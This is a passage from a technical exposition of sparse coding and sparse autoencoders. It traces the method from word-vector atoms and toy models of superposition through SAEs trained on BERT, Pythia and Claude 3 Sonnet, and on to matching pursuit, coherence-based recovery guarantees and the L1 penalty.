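- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The last atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two are often wrong. A higher limit would mostly add more wrong atoms. The squared coefficients of a word add up to roughly the squared length of its vector, so additional coefficients have to be small and are hard to distinguish from noise. The formula implies a similar problem for rare senses, because a sense that accounts for 2% of a word's uses has only 2% of the weight in the sum.

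Arora and colleagues chose the number of atoms by running the algorithm several times from different random starting points. Most atoms from one run had a close match in another, and merging the duplicates left about 2,000. Around 100 atoms had no clear meaning, either because they appeared in the sparse codes of many words or because no word was close to them.

As an external check, Arora and colleagues used 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses listed in WordNet, a lexical database. College students described each sense with eight related words. In each test, the algorithm received an ambiguous word and 20 candidate senses, some of which belonged to other words, and had to pick out the word's true senses. When it returned four senses, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who weren't native English speakers did about as well. The result doesn't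 depend on the atoms alone. The algorithm also compared each candidate with the full word vector, because WordNet distinguishes far more senses than 2,000 atoms can represent.

### Vectors that change with context

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes a new vector for each token (a word or a fragment of one) at every layer. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "left" can have different vectors in "she left the room" and "her left hand". Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*.

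Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to these vectors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT base, a transformer with 768-dimensional vectors, because they reasoned that each layer's vector contains what the lower layers have added.

Yun and colleagues minimized squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative coefficients and atoms of length at most 1. They found the coefficients for each vector by running 1,000 steps of FISTA, an iterative algorithm for sparse inference, rather than using an encoder. They updated the dictionary 200,000 times, using 200 vectors each time, which took about two days on one graphics card.

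One atom represented "left" as a verb. At the input layer, the word vectors with the largest coefficients on this atom included "left" in several senses, but by layer 4 they included only the verb. Yun and colleagues then tested the atom on sentences containing "left" from a corpus with human part-of-speech labels. A classifier using only the atom's coefficient at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. This is strong evidence for one atom, but Yun and colleagues chose it after seeing what it responded to.

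Other atoms represented patterns that appeared only in later layers. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 contexts fit this pattern at layer 4 or 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.

Yun and colleagues also tested their labels by editing sentences. An atom labeled as consecutive adjectives had a coefficient of 9.5 on a string of enthusiastic adjectives in a music review. The coefficient was 9.2 when other positive adjectives were substituted, but 6.2 with neutral ones such as "electronic". The drop suggests that the atom represents something narrower than consecutive adjectives, perhaps the style of reviews. Labels based on the strongest examples can miss such distinctions.

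### Superposition in toy models

Yun and colleagues hypothesized that activations are sparse sums of atoms from a dictionary with more atoms than the activations have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement in small networks. They wanted to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

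Let z be a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise it is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into an activation with only m numbers, where m is less than n, and then tries to restore it:

a = Dz and z′ = ReLU(Dᵀa + b)

Training adjusts D and b to minimise Σⱼ Iⱼ(zⱼ − z′ⱼ)², where Iⱼ is the importance of feature j. The first equation is the sparse linear model, with the features as the code and their directions as the atoms. The second has the same form as an SAE's encoder, but an SAE finds the code for a given activation, whereas the toy network starts from the code and learns an activation that preserves it.

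Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores and their arrangement depend on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

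An even smaller case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, with d₁ = 1, d₂ = −1 and b = 0. If z = (0.7, 0), the activation is 0.7. Its dot products with the two directions are 0.7 and −0.7, and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the network recovers z exactly. If z = (0.7, 0.5), the activation is 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features. The alternative is to store only the first feature and always output the average value of the second.

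If each feature is active independently with probability p, the expected squared error is p²/3 for the shared dimension and p/3 − p²/4 for the alternative.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Store one feature | Store both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7. It causes errors only when both features are active, which quickly becomes rare as p falls. Elhage and colleagues found a similar switch in trained networks and called it a phase change, because the best arrangement changes abruptly as sparsity or importance varies.

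In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model.

If two features are correlated and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum and discards their difference. No method, including dictionary learning, can then separate them using the activations, because the activations no longer contain that difference.

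The toy models show that a network can use superposition when its inputs consist of many sparse features. Elhage and colleagues built that condition into the data, citing Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper to support it, and said it was very unclear which of their findings would generalise to real networks. They also had no settled definition of a feature, but provisionally defined it as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

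### From compressed sensing to sparse coding

Compressed sensing studies how to recover a list of n numbers from a linear projection onto fewer than n dimensions. This is impossible in general, but often possible if the list is sparse. Elhage and colleagues gave the possibility of recovering sparse lists as one reason to think superposition plausible. Another was that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) analyses the toy model using compressed sensing and frame theory, which studies overcomplete sets of vectors.

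Standard compressed sensing assumes that the projection is known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural representations and turns to sparse coding, which learns the projection along with the codes. Language models therefore require dictionary learning as well as sparse inference.

Elhage and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022. They proposed, as one way to deal with superposition, finding an overcomplete basis for the activations of an ordinary network, which they called a relatively standard sparse coding problem. This would be difficult at the scale of a large language model, where the data might form a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and the dictionary might need a thousand times as many atoms as neurons. Researchers also wouldn't know the right number of atoms in advance.

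Another proposal was to train networks that have no superposition. In the toy models, an L1 penalty on the activations removed it, but the networks performed worse. Elhage and colleagues expected the loss in performance to be large in language models, which seem to have many very sparse features.

### Recovering known features with an autoencoder

Later in 2022, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, released an interim report on a one-layer SAE trained with squared error and an L1 penalty. They chose it as one of the simplest and most scalable forms of sparse coding. For the general method, they cited a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field, work on basis pursuit by Chen and colleagues, and work by Donoho and colleagues.

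They tested whether such an SAE finds the right atoms by generating artificial activations from known atoms. They drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and added a few together for each data point. Some directions occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together. The SAE's atoms had length 1, and its decoder had no added constant.

Sharkey and colleagues measured recovery by *mean max cosine similarity*. For each true direction gᵢ, they found the learned atom with the highest cosine, and then averaged over the n true directions:

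(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

If three true directions have best matches of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, the score is 0.79. The measure ignores atoms that are not the best match for any true direction, so a dictionary can score high while containing many spurious atoms.

The SAE recovered almost all of the true directions when the dictionary had between one and eight times as many atoms as there were directions. When the two numbers were equal, penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3 worked well, and larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. This slightly surprised Sharkey and colleagues, who had thought the SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong atoms, as it did when the penalty was too low. Reconstruction error is therefore not enough to tell whether an SAE has found the right dictionary, just as it wasn't enough to pick out one code in the example with three atoms.

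As with Olshausen and Field's artificial images, the data satisfied the method's assumptions. Sharkey and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from a six-layer transformer that they had trained on Wikipedia. The activations came from its MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. They had no true directions to compare against, so they relied on indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same atoms. The results differed enough from those on artificial data that Sharkey and colleagues called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

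### Interpretable features and how to score them

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made a stronger case. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. Both groups minimised squared error plus an L1 penalty.

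Thousands of features are too many for people to judge one by one, so both groups also scored them automatically. OpenAI researchers had introduced the procedure for neurons earlier that year. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses only this description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

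Cunningham and colleagues reported that their SAE features were more interpretable than individual neurons, random directions, and directions found by PCA and ICA. Bricken and colleagues compared their features with neurons, and also had a person rate features and neurons without knowing which was which. The features scored higher in both comparisons.

These scores measure how well a short description predicts a feature's activity, so they depend partly on how well the language model writes and applies descriptions. A feature active only on the word "the" would be easy to describe and predict even if it contributed nothing to an explanation of the network, while a feature the network relies on could score badly if it had no short description.

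Bricken and colleagues could test some features without relying on a language model's judgement. If a feature appeared to represent Arabic script or DNA sequences, they could define the relevant set of tokens in advance and calculate how much more likely those tokens became when the feature was active. However, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) notes that this test doesn't extend to abstract features, which have no fixed set of tokens.

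### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, to find out whether the method would work on a commercial language model. They used the residual stream at the middle layer because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layers, which reduced the compute needed for training, and because they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They describe an SAE as a specific approximation of dictionary learning.

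They scaled the activations so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, and then minimised

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ‖dⱼ‖, with λ = 5

If the penalty multiplies each coefficient by the length of its atom, the atoms don't need to have length 1, because lengthening an atom and shrinking its coefficient to match no longer lowers the penalty.

The three dictionaries differed greatly in how many of their atoms were in use. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

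| Atoms in the dictionary | Share dead | Atoms in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore unexplained, compared with 10% in Olshausen and Field's experiment on image patches. The shortfall may come partly from the L1 penalty, which makes coefficients smaller than they should be, and partly from features missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete, so failing to find a concept in it is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept.

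They also report a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it. Rare word senses pose the same kind of difficulty, because representing something that seldom appears in the data does little to reduce the training loss.

The features that Templeton and colleagues examined most closely include one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain sciences. Many features were active for the same concept in several languages, and some were active for images of it, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Other features seemed relevant to safety, including ones for deception, bias and security flaws in code. The researchers caution that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

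To test their labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages in which a feature was active on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label clearly fits the text). The ratings measure only whether the concept is present when the feature is active, so a feature can score well and still be inactive in many passages that contain the concept. They had selected these features because their meanings were straightforward. For a larger sample, they used the automated procedure from 2023, with neurons as the baseline.

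Templeton and colleagues also changed the coefficients of individual features while the model was running. The model's output changed in ways consistent with the labels, which shows that the directions can influence behaviour and that the labels describe more than a correlation with the input. However, a direction can have this effect even if the model doesn't normally use it for that purpose. They acknowledge that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

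Choosing the SAE itself raised a similar problem, because there was no agreed measure of a good dictionary. They used the training loss as a proxy, since dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable features. When they chose the best number of features and training steps for each computing budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law as the budget grew. This let them plan large training runs, but a lower loss means only a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the L1 penalty.

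### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

By 2026, SAEs had become one of several related tools. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that SAEs build directly on decades of sparse coding research, and cover them alongside two newer kinds of network. *Transcoders* use a sparse code to predict the output of part of a network from its input, so researchers can follow a computation through that part instead of only describing the activations on one side of it. *Crosscoders* are used to find features that several layers share. Yun and colleagues trained one dictionary on every layer of BERT for the same reason.

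The survey also discusses the weaknesses of SAEs as a separate topic. Besides dead features, it lists duplicated features, features that split into narrower ones or absorb one another, and dictionaries that change when training is repeated with a different random seed. It also lists identifiability, the question of whether the activations determine a single correct dictionary.

Barez and colleagues suggest that this kind of research could improve safety by helping people monitor models and steer their behaviour. But they say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable for the most serious failures, and warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. They distinguish between researchers who want a complete account of how a model works and those who judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task. An SAE that helps to detect a particular behaviour may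 satisfy the practical researchers even if its atoms aren't the model's own features, but a complete account requires atoms that are.

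## Matching pursuit: choosing atoms one at a time

Olshausen and Field learned their dictionary from data, as did the researchers who later decomposed word vectors and language model activations. In the early 1990s, signal-processing researchers usually chose the dictionary in advance, so they only had to solve sparse inference. Mathematicians later proved conditions under which an algorithm finds the right code for a known dictionary. Their theorems hold for any dictionary, including an SAE's decoder.

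### Fixed dictionaries for sounds and images

One second of music on a CD takes about 40,000 numbers to store. The Fourier transform is the classical way to describe such a signal with fewer numbers. It writes the signal as a sum of sine waves, which works well for smooth signals, as Mallat explains in *Sparse Representations* (2009). But a sine wave extends over the whole recording, so a brief event such as a spoken word needs many waves that cancel one another everywhere else. Wavelets are short, and a few of them can describe a sudden jump. They are less efficient for edges that follow a smooth curve across an image, so Candès and Donoho introduced elongated atoms called curvelets to describe these edges.

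Sine waves and many families of wavelets form orthonormal bases, which have as many atoms as the signal has dimensions, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. In such a basis, the best approximation with M atoms is easy to find because it uses the M atoms whose dot products with the signal, called coefficients, are largest in magnitude. In Mallat's example of a 256 × 256 pixel image, keeping the largest sixteenth of the wavelet coefficients leaves a squared error of 0.5% of the image's total, compared with 1.4% for keeping the same number of coefficients at the coarsest scales.

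A recording may contain both steady tones and sharp clicks, and no single basis suits both. A redundant, or overcomplete, dictionary combines several families of atoms to handle both. With such a dictionary, keeping the atoms with the largest dot products no longer works, because several overlapping atoms can match the same part of the signal. Finding the optimal code is NP-hard, so researchers such as Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, used fast methods that give good but not necessarily optimal codes.

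### The greedy algorithm

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, proposed choosing the atoms one at a time. Their algorithm keeps track of a residual r, the part of the signal that the chosen atoms do not yet account for. At the start, r equals the signal x and every coefficient is zero. With atoms of length 1, matching pursuit repeats four steps:

1. Compute the match dⱼ·r between the residual and every atom.
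2. Choose the atom whose match has the largest absolute value.
3. Add the match to that atom's coefficient.
4. Subtract the match times the atom from r.

Matching pursuit stops when the residual is small enough or after a fixed number of rounds. Mallat and Zhang used a dictionary of Gabor functions, which are fading waves that resemble simple-cell receptive fields. From the result, they mapped how a signal's energy is distributed over time and frequency.

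The subtraction leaves a residual perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so by Pythagoras' theorem each round reduces the squared length of the residual by the square of the match. The error therefore never rises, and Mallat and Zhang proved that it approaches the smallest error the dictionary allows.

Like Olshausen and Field's inner loop, matching pursuit subtracts what the active atoms already explain, but it adjusts only one coefficient per round instead of all of them together.

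### Three atoms where two are enough

Matching pursuit can go wrong with the dictionary from the earlier example, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let x = d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1).

| Round | Matches with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Atom chosen | Added to its coefficient | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1.4 | d₃ | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| 2 | 0.16, −0.12, 0 | d₁ | 0.16 | (0, −0.12) |
| 3 | 0, −0.12, −0.096 | d₂ | −0.12 | (0, 0) |

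The final code is (0.16, −0.12, 1.4), which uses three atoms, although (1, 1, 0) also reproduces x exactly with only two. The first choice, d₃, is the best single atom, reducing the squared error from 2 to 0.04, but the algorithm never revises that choice. Someone reading the code would conclude that x consists almost entirely of d₃, although d₃ played no part in producing x.

The coefficient of d₂ is negative because the first round supplies 1.12 in the second dimension, where x has only 1, and the third round uses d₂ to remove the excess. *Dark Energy in Sparse Atomic Estimations* (Sturm, Shynk and colleagues, 2008) describes the same effect in audio. Matching pursuit can choose an atom with energy at moments when the recording has none, and later atoms then have to cancel that energy. Such atoms can disappear entirely from the reconstructed sound, so their presence in a code doesn't mean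 that the signal contains anything like them.

### Refitting the coefficients

Matching pursuit can also be slow, because subtracting one atom may worsen the fit of another. Suppose the dictionary contains only d₂ and d₃, which overlap by 0.8. The algorithm usually has to alternate between them, and each round after the first shortens the residual by only 20%, so ten more rounds leave 11% of the length that remained after the first.

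Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, used a similar example with two atoms in a plane to motivate a modified algorithm. The new algorithm chooses atoms the same way, but after each choice it recomputes the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares. The residual is then perpendicular to every chosen atom instead of only the last one, so the algorithm never chooses the same atom twice. For a dictionary of p atoms, it reaches the smallest possible error in at most p rounds.

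For x = (1, 1), orthogonal matching pursuit also begins with d₃ and then adds d₁. Refitting the two coefficients gives the code (0.25, 0, 1.25), which reconstructs x exactly, so the algorithm stops, even though x was produced from d₁ and d₂. Minimising L1 gives the same code, which has an L1 norm of 1.5, compared with 2 for the original code (1, 1, 0). The two methods can therefore agree on the wrong support.

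Refitting adds computation to each round, and whether it reduces the total depends on the signal. Pati and colleagues compared the algorithms using a dictionary of 351 wavelets. For one signal, the orthogonal version needed far fewer rounds but three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. For another signal, an exact combination of three atoms, the orthogonal version found the combination in three rounds, while ordinary matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation. They conjectured that refitting would take less computation for very redundant dictionaries.

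### When the sparsest code is unique

Three different codes reproduce x = (1, 1) with two atoms: (1, 1, 0), (0.25, 0, 1.25) and approximately (0, −0.33, 1.67). Nothing in x favours one of them, so no algorithm could reliably have found d₁ and d₂ from it. We therefore need to know whether the sparse code is unique before asking whether an algorithm finds the right one.

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with non-zero coefficients adds up to zero. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k non-zero coefficients, reproduce the same x. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero coefficients, and multiplying it by D gives zero, so some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no such set exists, so x has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero coefficients.

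In the example, any two atoms are independent, but 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ − d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3 and only one-atom codes are guaranteed to be unique. A dictionary in m dimensions has a spark of at most m + 1, so the criterion covers at most m/2 active atoms. The spark of most dictionaries is unknown. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) that computing it is typically intractable.

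*Coherence* is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between two different atoms:

μ = max |dᵢ·dⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j

In the example, the overlaps are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so μ = 0.8. Coherence gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose that s atoms are dependent, and let dⱼ be the one with the largest coefficient cⱼ in the combination that adds up to zero. Taking the dot product of the combination with dⱼ shows that the other s − 1 atoms have to cancel cⱼ. Each of them can contribute at most μ|cⱼ|, so (s − 1)μ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code with k atoms is the unique sparsest one if

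k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

With μ = 0.8, the limit is 1.125, so the result covers only codes with one atom.

The *restricted isometry property* considers larger groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property of order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s non-zero coefficients. In other words, D approximately preserves the length of sparse codes. If the constant for order 2k is below 1, D cannot turn the difference between two codes with k atoms into zero, so each such code is unique. Showing that L1 minimisation finds the code requires a smaller constant. In the three-atom dictionary, the constant is 0.8 for order 2 and 1 for order 3, because the code (0.6, 0.8, −1) has positive length but produces zero. Checking the property directly means examining every group of s atoms, so it is no easier to establish for a large trained dictionary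 than the spark is.

### A guarantee for greedy and L1 methods

Even when the sparsest code is unique, it may be hard to find. The inequality that guarantees uniqueness, k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, also guarantees that two practical algorithms will find the code. Donoho and Elad proved this in 2003 for minimising L1 among the exact codes, and Tropp proved in 2004 that orthogonal matching pursuit finds it in k rounds.

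For the greedy method, the inequality follows from a short argument. Let x be a combination of k atoms, and let a be the largest absolute value among its coefficients. The atom with that coefficient has a match of at least a − (k − 1)μa, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can reduce its match by at most μa. An atom outside the support has a match of at most kμa. The first choice is therefore correct if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is the inequality rearranged. After refitting, the residual is again a combination of the k atoms and has zero match with those already chosen, so the argument applies to every later round.

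Gribonval and Nielsen (2003), in *Approximation with highly redundant dictionaries*, proved a related guarantee using a quantity they defined, the spread of a dictionary. Any code with no more non-zero coefficients than the spread is the unique minimiser of L0, L1 and a family of measures between them.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For x = d₁ − d₂ = (1, −1), the matches with the three atoms are 1, −1 and −0.2, so orthogonal matching pursuit chooses d₁ and d₂, and minimising L1 also gives the code (1, −1, 0). Both methods failed on d₁ + d₂, which has the same support. A guarantee based on coherence has to cover the worst-case signs and support, so it excludes many codes that the algorithms would recover.

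Mallat describes a more specific test by Tropp, the exact recovery criterion, which applies to one support at a time. The test approximates each atom outside the support as closely as possible with a combination of the atoms inside it, then adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the sum is below 1 for every outside atom, the algorithms recover any code with that support. The support {d₁, d₂} fails the test because the sum for the outside atom d₃ is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, the same sum that favoured d₃ under the L1 penalty.

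### What the guarantee covers in a sparse autoencoder

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions. Suppose an SAE for this model has 16,384 atoms. So many atoms can't all be perpendicular, and the *Welch bound* gives the lowest possible coherence of p atoms in m dimensions:

μ ≥ √((p − m) / (m(p − 1)))

The bound follows from the p × p table of dot products between atoms. Because the atoms lie in only m dimensions, the squares of all the entries add up to at least p²/m. The p diagonal entries are all 1, so the squares of the other p(p − 1) entries add up to at least p²/m − p. Their average is at least (p − m)/(m(p − 1)), and the largest square is at least as large as the average.

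For the SAE, the Welch bound is about 0.0193, so (1 + 1/μ)/2 is at most 26.4. Even with a perfectly arranged dictionary, the guarantee would cover no more than 26 active atoms. Adding atoms barely changes this limit, because the Welch bound approaches 1/√m as p grows. Covering k active atoms in a large dictionary requires roughly 4k² dimensions.

The largest overlap between atoms is higher in real dictionaries than in the perfect one. If 16,384 atoms point in independent random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest overlap among their roughly 134 million pairs is typically around 0.12, and the guarantee covers up to four active atoms. A single pair of near-duplicates with an overlap of 0.9 would reduce that limit to one, however well separated the other atoms were. Faruqui and colleagues' codes for words had about 270 non-zero coefficients in only 300 dimensions, and the SAEs for Claude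 3 Sonnet used up to 300 features per token. Coherence therefore can't guarantee that such codes are the sparsest ones or that an algorithm has found them.

### Random dictionaries and compressed sensing

Much larger supports are recoverable if the dictionary has no unfavourable structure. Candès and Tao, and separately Donoho, proved results of this kind for random measurements, and their work became the foundation of compressed sensing. In a typical result, D has random Gaussian entries, and with high probability it has the restricted isometry property for codes with k active atoms once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times

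k log(p/k)

The number of dimensions needed therefore grows almost in proportion to k instead of k². Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts, with 100 active at once. The formula gives about 920 dimensions if the unstated constant is 1. They say that recovering the concepts with a linear map takes about 20,000 dimensions, and that a typical transformer has 4,096, which is enough for the first method but not the second.

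For the SAE with 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 atoms, the same formula allows about 745 active atoms if the constant is 1 and about 284 if it is 2. Both figures are far above 26, and the larger supports reported for SAEs would fall within or near that range. The difference comes from the assumptions:

- The entries of D are random and independent, so near-duplicates or groups of similar atoms are extremely unlikely.
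- The algorithm knows D and uses it to solve an optimisation problem for each data point.
- The data point really is a sparse combination of the atoms, with at most a small amount of noise.

In compressed sensing, engineers can satisfy the first assumption by designing a measuring device with random coefficients. The directions in a language model come from training instead, and related concepts may well have similar directions. If similar atoms also tend to be active together, the supports that occur in practice are among the hardest to recover, and we can infer little about them from a result about typical random dictionaries.

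The second assumption also matters. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations from known atoms and gave the true dictionary to FISTA, the iterative algorithm that Yun and colleagues applied to BERT. FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly at every scale tested, even for combinations of atoms absent from the training data. Superposition therefore need not prevent recovery when the true dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes.

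### Matching pursuit as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder

The encoder of an ordinary SAE doesn't subtract anything before deciding which atoms are active. Consider a simple one-pass method that computes dⱼ·x for every atom and keeps the k largest matches in absolute value. Let a be the largest coefficient in the true code and b the smallest non-zero one, again in absolute value. The weakest active atom has a match of at least b − (k − 1)μa, while an inactive atom can have a match of up to kμa. The method is certain to find the support only if

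k < (1 + b/(aμ))/2

When all the coefficients are equal, the limit is the same as before. When the weakest is a tenth of the strongest, the limit for the best possible dictionary in the Gemma example falls from 26 active atoms to three. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this loss because it subtracts the strong atoms before it looks for the weak ones. A trained encoder can do better than the simple one-pass method because its weights may differ from the atoms, but it must still separate them in one pass.

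Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the usual SAE encoder with matching pursuit. They *unrolled* the algorithm, writing a fixed number of its rounds as successive layers of a network so that gradient descent can train the dictionary through them. Their MP-SAE first subtracts a learned constant vector from the input, then performs T rounds. Each round chooses one atom, records its coefficient and subtracts its contribution. The encoder and decoder share a dictionary, so the MP-SAE has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE of the same size. A code has at most T active atoms, but computing it takes T successive comparisons with the dictionary instead of one.

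Costa and colleagues compared the matching pursuit SAE with four one-pass SAEs on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. One used ReLU with an L1 penalty. The other three were JumpReLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero; TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each input; and BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number kept per input across a batch.

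With 1,000 atoms, the MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than the other SAEs at every level of sparsity. With ten active atoms per image, its reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while theirs levelled off. It also reconstructed the outputs of four large vision models better at comparable sparsity.

Costa and colleagues compared the dictionaries using the *Babel function*. For each atom, this function adds up the overlaps with the r atoms most similar to it, and its value is the largest of these sums. In the three-atom dictionary, it is 0.8 for r = 1 and 1.4 for r = 2. Unlike coherence, it distinguishes a dictionary with one similar pair from one in which many atoms resemble one another.

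The MP-SAE learned a dictionary with more overlap than any one-pass SAE, but the atoms it used together for a given image overlapped less. Among the one-pass SAEs, those with more overlap in the dictionary also had more among the atoms active together. The ReLU version had the most of both, and TopK had the least. Costa and colleagues conclude that one-pass encoders implicitly rely on nearly orthogonal atoms, which limits their ability to extract correlated features. They report the same pattern for large vision models, although one sentence in their appendix states the reverse.

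The conclusion agrees with the inequality for one-pass methods. If a network's true features overlap strongly, an ordinary SAE may learn more widely separated atoms because its encoder can handle them, even though they match the features less well. But the MNIST experiment can't show that this happens, because nobody knows the true atoms of handwritten digits. A more thorough search should also give better reconstruction with the same number of atoms, whether or not the atoms are right.

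The order in which the MP-SAE chose atoms is open to a similar doubt. The atoms with the largest average coefficients looked like whole digits, and the encoder tended to choose them in the first rounds. Later atoms looked like pen strokes and corrected the outline. Costa and colleagues take this as a hint of hierarchical structure, and the companion paper *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) develops the idea for features that overlap within one level of a hierarchy but not between levels. But a greedy algorithm tends to choose broad atoms first whether or not the data are hierarchical. In the three-atom example, it chose d₃, which resembled the whole of x, and then used d₁ and d₂ for small corrections, although x was the sum of d₁ and d₂.

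*From Flat to Hierarchical* also describes each new feature as explaining variance orthogonal to what the earlier ones have captured. Ordinary matching pursuit only ensures that the residual is orthogonal to the most recently chosen atom. In the third round of the example, the residual again had a match of −0.096 with d₃, even though the first round had already subtracted that atom's contribution. Keeping the residual orthogonal to all the earlier atoms would require the refitting step used in orthogonal matching pursuit.

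The MP-SAE also differs from Mallat and Zhang's algorithm in choosing the atom with the largest match, rather than the match with the largest absolute value. Given x = (1, 1), it proceeds as before for two rounds and leaves the residual (0, −0.12). The matches are now 0, −0.12 and −0.096. The largest is 0, for d₁, so further rounds add nothing and the reconstruction stays at (1, 1.12). Costa and colleagues cite Mallat and Zhang's proof that the error approaches the smallest possible value, but that proof depends on choosing by absolute value. Under the MP-SAE's rule, the error never rises, but it can stop falling early unless the dictionary also contains atoms pointing in the opposite directions.

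## The L1 penalty: basis pursuit, the lasso and shrinkage

Matching pursuit adds atoms one at a time and never removes one. The main alternative in signal processing chooses all the coefficients together by minimising a loss that includes a penalty on their L1 norm, and the first SAEs for language models used the same penalty. The L1 penalty makes a hard search tractable, but it makes the active coefficients too small.

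### Why the sum of absolute values

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that finding the code with the fewest non-zero coefficients is a combinatorial problem. The three-atom example with x = (1.2, 1.6) shows why small improvements in L0 don't lead to the answer. Along the line of exact codes from (1.2, 1.6, 0) to (0, 0, 2), L0 is 2 at the start, 1 at the end and 3 everywhere in between, so it doesn't show which direction leads to the sparser code. L1 falls steadily along the same line, so an algorithm can reach the sparser code by reducing L1.

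This works because the L1 norm is convex, meaning that the norm of the midpoint between two codes is never more than the average of their norms. Among penalties that sum |z|^q over the coefficients, only q = 1 gives both convexity and exact zeros. The sum is not convex if q is below 1, and it seldom produces exact zeros if q is above 1.

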